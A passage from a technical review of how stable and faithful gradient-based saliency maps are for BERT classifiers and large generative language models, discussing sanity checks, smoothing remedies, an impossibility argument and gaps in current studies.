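Yin and colleagues measured both stability and faithfulness on the same BERT classifier. They measured stability by the Spearman correlation after a search for the most damaging synonyms. They tested faithfulness in several ways, two of which appear below. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the highest-scoring words are removed, so higher is better. Sensitivity is the smallest change to those words' embeddings that flips the prediction, so lower is better. Occlusion, one of the methods compared, scores each word by how much the output drops when a neutral token replaces it.

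| Method, on SST-2 | Stability | Comprehensiveness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.850 | 0.371 | 0.546 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.729 | 0.420 | 0.711 |
| Occlusion | 0.604 | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.562 | 0.626 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.336 | 0.257 | 0.814 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | 0.202 | 0.853 |

In the first four rows, comprehensiveness rises as stability falls. The contrast is even sharper on Yelp reviews, where LIME had a stability of 0.002 and the highest comprehensiveness of any method. Stability is therefore a poor substitute for comprehensiveness. However, Input×Gradient does badly on all three measures, so instability doesn't indicate a good explanation either.

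The plain gradient is the most stable method in the table and also has the best sensitivity. So whether stable methods are also more faithful depends on how faithfulness is tested. Tests that delete words probably favour occlusion and LIME, which also work by hiding words, while tests that move embeddings favour gradients. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods on one BERT classifier, and each ranked first under some version of the test. One ranked first when they deleted important words, another when they replaced those words with words that BERT predicted, and the third when they blanked out unimportant words.

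### Randomising the model's weights

A different test checks whether a map depends on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the new maps with the old. For the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. If a method's maps stay the same after randomisation, they can't be showing what the model learned.

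*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes a companion test that compares a normal model's maps with those of a model trained on shuffled labels. It also repeats the best-known result, that Guided Backpropagation maps don't depend on the model's parameters or training data. That result may not apply to most of the language models discussed here, because their "Guided Backpropagation" maps are probably plain gradients.

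Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran both tests on text, using BERT and SST-2. They randomised the layers one after another, starting nearest the output. The IG maps no longer resembled the originals once the layer nearest the output was random, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero. Shuffling the training labels also produced visibly different maps.

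IG did worse on images because it multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the picture, so its outlines appear in the map whatever the model's weights are. A text map sums these products over hundreds of embedding entries, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative products largely cancel. Their evidence is thin, because they examined one sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", with ten random trials per layer, and then checked that averages over ten sentences looked similar.

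They also report instability, the largest relative change in the map under small random changes to the embeddings. It was 0.33 for the IG maps of the trained BERT. As they randomised more layers, it stayed between 0.27 and 0.34, and it was 0.28 when only the lowest of the twelve transformer layers still had its trained weights. So the maps remained about as steady even when the model could no longer classify sentiment. Kokhlikyan and colleagues read the low values as a sign of more trustworthy explanations. The maps may well describe the randomised network accurately, but their steadiness doesn't reveal that the network can't classify sentiment.

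Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. A method that assigned random scores would pass, because its maps would never resemble one another, but it would fail any test of stability. The fixed map from the previous example would pass a stability test but fail the randomisation test. Running both tests therefore catches both kinds of useless map, while either test alone would miss one.

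Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that the original tests used unsigned scores. If new weights turn the scores (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) into (−0.5, 0.4, −0.1), every word's score changes sign, but the absolute values stay the same. The paper also cites evidence that some methods fail because of the task rather than because they ignore the weights.

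Neither Marjanović and colleagues nor Kokhlikyan and colleagues report this test for SmoothGrad on GPT-2 or OPT, where it would be most useful. If the maps stayed much the same with random weights, their stability would come from the architecture or SmoothGrad's averaging, and would not be evidence of what the models had learned.

### Telling the two causes apart

Applying several methods to the same model and the same edits can help show whether a saliency map changed because of the model or because of the method. If all the maps change together, the model is the more likely cause. Yin and colleagues found stability scores ranging from 0.336 to 0.850 across methods on one BERT classifier, so the method clearly matters. But their search chose different edits for each method, and their plain-gradient scores are the lengths of gradient vectors, which don't change if every sign reverses. Using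 the same edits and signed scores for all methods would make the comparison cleaner.

Yin and colleagues also repeated their tests on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. On SST-2, the stability of Input×Gradient was 0.692 for the BiLSTM, twice its value for BERT, while the plain gradient was about equally stable on both (0.860 and 0.850). The poor result for Input×Gradient on BERT therefore seems to come from the combination of method and model. The embeddings may be part of the reason, since Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by them and the two models use different ones.

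A third check compares the model's hidden states before and after an edit, as Agarwal and colleagues' relative representation stability metric does. If the hidden states change a lot, the change in the saliency map may be justified. If they barely change but the map changes a lot, the most likely cause is a flaw in the saliency method. Even then, the gradient may be correct, because a function's slope can change sharply where its output barely changes.

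The most direct check would test the faithfulness of both maps on both versions of the text. A researcher would delete the top words of the old map from the original and the edited sentence, then do the same with the top words of the new map. Suppose the model's output drops by these invented amounts:

| Words deleted | Original sentence | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Top words of the old map | 0.50 | 0.20 |
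| Top words of the new map | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Each map is better for its own sentence, so the model probably started to rely on different words. If the old map's words gave the larger drop in both sentences, the new map would be worse. If all four numbers were about 0.50, the sentence would contain several words that matter equally, and the two maps would have picked different ones. Ju and colleagues found that the result can depend on how the words are removed, so the researcher should repeat the test, replacing the words instead of deleting them.

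### What the remedies do to faithfulness

**Averaging over noise.** SmoothGrad is known to make saliency maps more stable, but its effect on their faithfulness in text is poorly documented. The best evidence on faithfulness comes from images. Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with IG on six image networks, using three measures that add or remove pixels in order of importance. SmoothGrad did worse in all 18 comparisons. For one vision transformer, restoring the highest-scoring pixels first gave a score of 0.37 with SmoothGrad and 0.54 with IG, where higher is better. Averaging may not be the cause, because IG also uses a baseline and multiplies by the input. Comparing SmoothGrad with the plain gradient would show the effect of averaging alone. SmoothGrad also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a gradient for every noisy copy of the input, and Myana and colleagues used 50 copies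 of each image.

**Searching nearby points.** Yin and colleagues propose a change to Input×Gradient that takes several small steps through embedding space, each in the direction that lowers the model's output fastest, and stays close to the original text. The total movement then takes the place of the gradient. On BERT, this improved stability and both measures of faithfulness on all three datasets:

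| Dataset | Stability | Comprehensiveness | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.336 → 0.605 | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.814 → 0.560 |
| Yelp | 0.559 → 0.628 | 0.240 → 0.275 | 1.363 → 1.079 |
| AG News | 0.390 → 0.590 | 0.081 → 0.205 | 1.379 → 1.028 |

A steadier map can also be more faithful, at least when the original method is poor. Ordinary IG still had higher stability and comprehensiveness than the improved version on all three datasets. The new method probably has an advantage on the sensitivity test, which uses the same kind of search. Applying the same idea to the plain gradient made little difference on SST-2, where stability rose only from 0.850 to 0.853.

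Softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, is a smooth version of the ReLU activation function, so its gradient changes gradually instead of jumping. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in an image network, and replaced max pooling with a smooth version too. Infidelity, which measures how badly a saliency map predicts the change in output when the input changes, fell sharply.

Infidelity can be misleading because it depends on the scale of the output. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised the last layer of the same kind of network, infidelity for IG fell from 2.84 to 0.06, although the network could no longer classify anything. Replacing ReLU with Softplus also means that the map explains a slightly different network, since at $x = 0$ Softplus gives 0.69 and ReLU gives 0. This change is of little use for text anyway, because OPT is the only one of the five language models that uses ReLU.

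**Training on noisy or adversarial text.** Ju and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a way to make a model reason more consistently before anyone judges its saliency maps, but they don't test it. Marjanović and colleagues leave training with added noise to future work. Sinha and colleagues tested an adversarially trained BERT but had no ordinary BERT to compare it with, so their results don't show what difference the training made. None of these studies measures how such training affects faithfulness. The training also produces a new model, so it doesn't help anyone who has to explain the one already in use.

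Ju and colleagues also suggest excluding low-confidence predictions. This would remove some doubtful cases but probably not most of the instability, because in the searches by Sinha and colleagues, RoBERTa's maps changed a lot while its confidence stayed high.

**Regularised IG paths.** Myana and colleagues propose Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG). Like IG, it moves from a baseline to the input, but at each step it divides the change in output among the inputs according to their squared gradients:

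$$\text{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\big[f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)})\big], \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th point on the path, $g_i$ is the gradient for input $i$ at that point, and $\tau$ is a temperature the user sets. Myana and colleagues split the change in a map into two parts. The first comes from the change in the model's output along the path, and its bound doesn't depend on $\tau$. The second comes from changes in the weights $w_i$, and its bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$.

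A higher temperature therefore gives steadier maps, but it also makes the scores more equal. Suppose there are two inputs with gradients of 2 and 1, and an edit reduces the first gradient to 1.5. The first input's share changes as follows:

| Temperature τ | Share before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.525 | 0.510 | 0.015 |

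As $\tau$ grows, both shares approach one half regardless of the gradients, so ERIG becomes another version of the map that never changes. Myana and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that a high temperature makes the features harder to tell apart.

In image experiments, ERIG was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method on average. On the measures of faithfulness, its average lead was only 0.44%. Those measures use only the order of the scores, so they can't detect a loss of contrast. In the table above, the first input ranks first at every temperature, even when its score is barely higher than the next one. Flatter maps could therefore explain part of the gain in stability, but probably not all of it, because ERIG was also about 24% better at locating objects in the images.

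ERIG has a further problem on text because its weights are always positive, which gives every word a score with the same sign at each step. If the output for "positive" rises steadily along the path, even a word that counts against that class gets a positive score. In "slow but charming", ERIG then couldn't show "slow" as evidence against a positive label, whereas IG could. Myana and colleagues tested only images, and a temperature of 3, which worked well for several of their networks, may not suit a language model's gradients.

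### An impossibility argument

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. All three words have special meanings here:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
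- **Complete:** the ranking has no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of IG.

For the proof, suppose "superb" and "wonderful" usually appear in the same reviews, so a model can rely on either. One training run produces a model that relies more on "superb", and another produces one that relies more on "wonderful". A complete ranking has to put one word above the other, say "superb" above "wonderful". A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second. Caraker and colleagues avoid the conflict by averaging importance scores over many models (they recommend at least 25) and accepting ties.

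Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check confirms the logic, but the result also requires correlated features to change places in the importance ranking between training runs. They give the most support for this in gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They report that importance rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. For neural networks, they argue only that the result holds if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant, and give no general formula for how dominant it becomes.

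The argument that such reversals are inevitable may not apply to fine-tuned transformers. It requires a training procedure that treats correlated features alike, and the paper lists built-in preferences as an exception. A pretrained model already has different embeddings for "superb" and "wonderful", so every fine-tuning run might favour the same word. One could test this by fine-tuning one BERT model with 25 random seeds and counting how often the words in such pairs swap ranks. The paper also discusses attention in language models, but attention weights are not gradient maps.

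The theorem concerns retraining rather than input edits such as typos, and a feature's overall importance rather than its score in one text. It also takes the importance scores as given, so a ranking can count as faithful even if the scores misrepresent the model.

The same reasoning applies when comparing two versions of a text instead of two models. If a model relies more on "superb" before an edit and more on "wonderful" after it, a ranking without ties that stays the same must be wrong for one of the versions. This is a more formal version of Ju and colleagues' objection. How often ordinary edits cause such a reversal in a transformer is an empirical question. Deleting each map's top words from both versions of the text would help answer it.

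## Do the findings hold for language models that generate text?

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which give one answer per text and therefore one saliency map. A model that generates text makes a new prediction for every token it adds, and a typo in the prompt can change both the generated text and how much each input token influences it.

### One map for every generated token

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) defines the map of a generated token as a list of scores, one for each prompt token and each token the model has already written. A 50-token answer to a 200-token prompt therefore has 50 maps, the first with 200 scores and the last with 249, for a total of 11,225 scores.

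Suppose a model continues "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo". If someone misspells "Japan" as "Jpaan", the model starts with "a" instead, as in "a city called Tokyo". The scores below are invented.

| Explained token and prompt | The | capital | of | Japan/Jpaan | is | Correlation with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tokyo", clean prompt | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |
| "a", misspelt prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.22 |
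| "Tokyo", misspelt prompt | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

The first two rows explain different words, so the difference between them doesn't show that the typo overturned the explanation. In the last row, the researcher places "Tokyo" after the misspelt prompt, as if the model had written it, and explains its probability there. This is like explaining the original class after noise changes a classifier's prediction. Keeping the output fixed matters more for generated text, because two answers that differ in one early token may have nothing in common afterwards.

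For a longer answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the researcher can fix the whole continuation and explain its log-probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient of this sum is the sum of the gradients for the individual tokens, so a single gradient computation covers the whole answer. But a prompt word that makes one token of the answer more likely and another less likely can get a score near zero. The fixed answer may also be one the model would rarely give to the noisy prompt, so studies should report its probability under both prompts along with the correlation.

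Averaging map stability over all the generated tokens has a different problem, which is that it includes tokens the model was almost certain to produce. Once a model has written "Tok", for example, the next piece is almost certain to be "yo". If a token has probability $p$ and nearly all the remaining probability is on one other token, the gradient of its log-probability is about $1-p$ times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. At $p = 0.999$, the scores are about a thousandth of what the logit difference would give. The Pearson correlation ignores scale, so this map would count as much as the map for the token that determined the answer, even though its scores are close to zero.

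### Memory, time and access

Computing a gradient with respect to the input takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the model. Ding and Koehn used 100 steps for IG and 30 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. With those settings, making a separate map for each token of a 50-token answer takes 5,000 gradient computations for IG and 1,500 for SmoothGrad. Making one map for the answer's summed log-probability takes only 100 for IG and 30 for SmoothGrad.

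Memory is often the tighter limit. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes, compared with a quarter of a gigabyte for the smallest GPT-2. The backward run also needs intermediate results from every layer, most of which ordinary text generation can discard. For a 1,000-token prompt in a model with 64 layers, storing one vector of 5,000 numbers per token at each layer takes 0.64 gigabytes, and a standard implementation stores many such vectors. Storing only each layer's input and recomputing the rest reduces memory use but requires roughly one more forward run.

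The experiment is still feasible despite these computing requirements. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues ran gradient methods on a 9-billion-parameter model, and Hu, Wang and colleagues computed gradients inside a 32-billion-parameter model in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026).

Outsiders can't compute gradients for models they can reach only through an interface, because doing so requires the weights. The interface takes in text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. It doesn't accept embeddings, so outsiders also can't estimate a gradient by slightly changing an embedding and observing the output. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, point out that such services typically don't offer full scoring of a continuation the user supplies. Without that scoring, even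 methods that only delete words can't hold the target fixed. The companies that run these models could do all of these tests themselves.

### An early test on next-word prediction

The largest model that Ding and Koehn (2021) tested was a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They replaced its final layer with one that predicts only whether the next verb is singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine. This gives every saliency map a fixed target, but it also turns the language model into a two-class classifier.

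They then swapped nouns for others of the same number or gender, as in the earlier example of the nun and the woman, and computed the Pearson correlation between the two maps. Their "vanilla" gradient method multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so it appears here as Input×Gradient. The LSTM is an older, recurrent network.

| Method | Transformer, verb number | Transformer, pronoun gender | LSTM, verb number | LSTM, pronoun gender |
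|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.532 | 0.447 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.481 | 0.560 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.736 | 0.735 |

The swaps should not change the model's reasoning, yet most of the transformer's correlations are between 0.35 and 0.65. The figures for verb sentences are less certain than those for pronouns because they come from only 24 templates, compared with 254 for pronouns.

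SmoothGrad was the steadiest method for the transformer, as it later was for GPT-2 used as a classifier. With GPT-2, the concern was that SmoothGrad's maps hardly depended on the words, but Ding and Koehn's maps did depend on them. In another test, a map passes if the noun that matches the predicted gender scores higher than the noun that doesn't. SmoothGrad passed 99.4% of the time on the pronoun sentences, where always choosing the nearer noun would pass half the time. Ding and Koehn had checked the amount of added noise on separate data, which may be why their maps still depended on the words.

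They also trained a 4-layer transformer to imitate the 16-layer one and compared the two models' saliency maps of the same text. Across four datasets, the correlations were 0.58 to 0.69 for SmoothGrad, 0.22 to 0.45 for IG and 0.10 to 0.29 for Input×Gradient. A model that imitates another's outputs may still compute them differently, so low correlations don't necessarily reflect a flaw in the saliency method. When they repeated the noun swaps on the small model, SmoothGrad's correlation rose from 0.775 to 0.932 for pronouns but fell from 0.604 to 0.569 for verbs. They found no consistent pattern across depths and widths either, and warn against applying results from one model configuration to another, a warning that applies even more to a model a hundred times as large.

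### Gradient methods on models of up to 9 billion parameters

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues report the most relevant recent results on gradient methods, but they measure faithfulness, not stability. Their own method, Noiser, adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the predicted next token unchanged, then takes the smallest of these amounts, $k_{\min}$. A token's score is the drop in the prediction's probability when only that token receives noise of size $k_{\min}$. As in SmoothGrad, the noise is part of the method. They never compare saliency maps before and after editing a prompt.

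The Noiser paper compared its method with five gradient methods, including Input×Gradient and IG, on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One task was to complete facts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". To measure faithfulness, the paper randomly blanked out parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score. It then divided the effect by the effect of using random scores and took the logarithm, so zero means no better than chance.

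| Method | Facts | Word pairs with a distracting sentence | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential IG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |

Noiser's lead may come partly from the scale of its scores. About 83% of its average on the facts comes from the half of the measure that blanks out high-scoring tokens. A method with larger scores blanks out more of the text, so it looks more faithful unless the researchers first put all methods on a common scale. The published formulas don't include that step.

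Marjanović and colleagues recommended IG for smaller models and suggested that other methods suit larger ones. On the facts, IG was more faithful than Input×Gradient for three of the six models (with 0.5, 1.5 and 9 billion parameters) and less faithful for the other three (1, 2 and 8 billion). Model size therefore didn't predict which method was more faithful, though it could still predict which is steadier.

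On the word pairs, eight of the nine rival methods have exactly the same scores for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. The two models answered 209 and 148 of these prompts correctly, so the evaluations can't have used identical samples. A copying error seems likely and would affect the word-pair averages of all three gradient methods in the table.

### Stability without gradients

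Long prompts often repeat themselves, for instance when a search tool returns overlapping passages. Sengupta and colleagues propose a method called RISE for this situation. It scores whole units of a prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage:

$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i; T \mid C_{-i})}{\sum_j I(C_j; T \mid C_{-j})}$$

Here $I(C_i; T \mid C_{-i})$ is the information that unit $C_i$ provides about the next token $T$ once the rest of the prompt, $C_{-i}$, is known. They tested GPT-2 on reading-comprehension questions with duplicated, paraphrased or reordered prompts, and counted only edits that left the answer unchanged. They did not test any gradient method, although a comparison in their introduction lists gradient maps as unstable.

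The paper's results are inconsistent. In the main comparison, the average Spearman correlation between old and new rankings is 0.31 for RISE, 0.68 for attention weights and 0.81 for deleting units one at a time. Yet the abstract calls RISE significantly more stable than such deletion methods. In the appendix, RISE scores 0.74 for duplication, 0.69 for paraphrases and 0.72 for reordering. These scores can't average to 0.31 if they come from the same runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

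Sengupta and colleagues defend the low figure by arguing that a repeated instruction no longer contributes anything unique, so its score should change. The same argument supports allowing a faithful map to change. But by their formula, two exact copies of an essential instruction both score zero, because each makes the other unnecessary. The map would then assign no importance to an instruction the model depended on. These zero scores also contradict their claim that adding redundant text never changes the scores of the original units.

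In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) score the words in a prompt through a model's interface. They remove or replace words, measure how much the meaning of the output changes, and fit a weighted linear model that predicts the size of that change from which words were altered. Each word's coefficient is its score. They applied the method to GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

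The stability measure is the Jaccard index, the share of words listed in the explanations of a prompt and a slightly edited version that appear in both. As with LIME, part of any shift may come from chance, and here the generated text can also vary. Repeating the explanation on the unedited prompt would show how much of the shift is chance. Neither this index nor RISE's rank correlations can show how stable gradient maps are, because those maps use the model's slope at one input rather than the effect of removing words.

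### Large internal shifts that leave the answer alone

Hu and colleagues (October 2026) used the largest open-weight models of any study that bears on whether a shift in the saliency map signals a changed output. They rewrote 500 multiple-choice questions in six ways each and gave them to Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. The models answer with a single letter, so the target is easy to hold fixed. Among questions a model had answered correctly, 8.1% of the rewrites led Qwen to a wrong answer and 7.2% led Gemma to one.

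The study measured how far each rewrite moved the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, but did not compute saliency maps. When only one of two rewrites of the same question broke Qwen's answer, that rewrite had moved the hidden state farther in 68% of cases.

The effect of a shift in the hidden state depends on its direction as well as its size. Let $m$ be the correct answer's logit minus that of its closest rival, $g$ the gradient of $m$ with respect to the hidden state, and $\delta$ the shift. For small shifts, $m$ changes by about $g \cdot \delta$. If $g = (1, 0)$, a shift of $(0, 5)$ leaves $m$ unchanged, while the smaller shift $(-1, 0)$ reduces it by 1. Hu and colleagues tested this on 72 rewrites that had changed Qwen's answer from correct to incorrect. Moving the hidden state halfway back to its value for the original question restored the correct answer in 51% of cases.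 Moving it the same distance in a random direction did so in 3%.

Map stability has the same limitation, because a Pearson correlation measures how much the pattern of scores has changed, but not whether the change favours the correct answer or its rival. The size of a map shift in a generating model is therefore weak evidence of whether its answer is about to change.

A warning based on map shifts would also have to outperform one based on the lead $m$ on the original question, which takes much less computation. For Qwen, that lead predicted which rewrites would fail with an AUROC of 0.869 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An estimate that multiplied the gradient at a middle layer by the shift reached only 0.683 and almost never predicted that an answer would change. This is further evidence that a gradient at one input describes whole-text edits poorly, though it tests an estimate of the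 output, not a saliency map.

Combining the lead with the size of the shift and its growth over two late layers raised the AUROC to 0.953. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the layers were chosen using the same questions. On a second set of questions, the lead alone did better than the combination (0.956 vs. 0.926), but only 15 rewrites in that set broke an answer.

### What these studies leave untested

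| Study | Largest model tested | Gradient maps? | Edited text? | Compares maps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Koehn | 247 million | yes | noun swaps | yes |
| Ghasemi Madani and colleagues | 9 billion | yes | no | no |
| Sengupta and colleagues | GPT-2 and a small OPT | no | yes | yes |
| Dehghani and colleagues | 70 billion | no | yes | yes |
| Hu and colleagues | 32 billion | no, but gradients of the answer's lead | yes | no, hidden states |

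None of the five studies compares gradient maps before and after typos or synonym swaps in a model with more than a billion parameters. The HETA study comes closest, with a test on Phi-3 medium that rewrote active sentences in the passive.

These five studies therefore don't show whether, at that scale, synonyms and keyboard slips move gradient maps less than leetspeak and unknown tokens do, or whether SmoothGrad stays as steady as it was on GPT-2 and OPT. They also don't show whether a search for damaging synonyms would succeed as often as it did on BERT-sized classifiers, or whether the kinds of noise that lower accuracy most also move the maps most. The arithmetic of completeness applies to a model of any size, but it doesn't give the size of the shifts.

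Tsuji and colleagues found that larger Gemma 2 models handle typos better. This doesn't show that their saliency maps are more stable, since a model can reach the same answer through a different computation.

The factual prompts that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used would make a good test. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters completes 875 of them correctly, and most answers are a single word, such as "basketball", which can serve as the fixed target. A researcher could make two altered copies of each prompt, one with a random word misspelled and one with the same word replaced by a synonym, and compute IG maps for the original and both copies. At 100 steps per map, this would take 262,500 gradient computations on very short texts, a small workload for one modern graphics processor.
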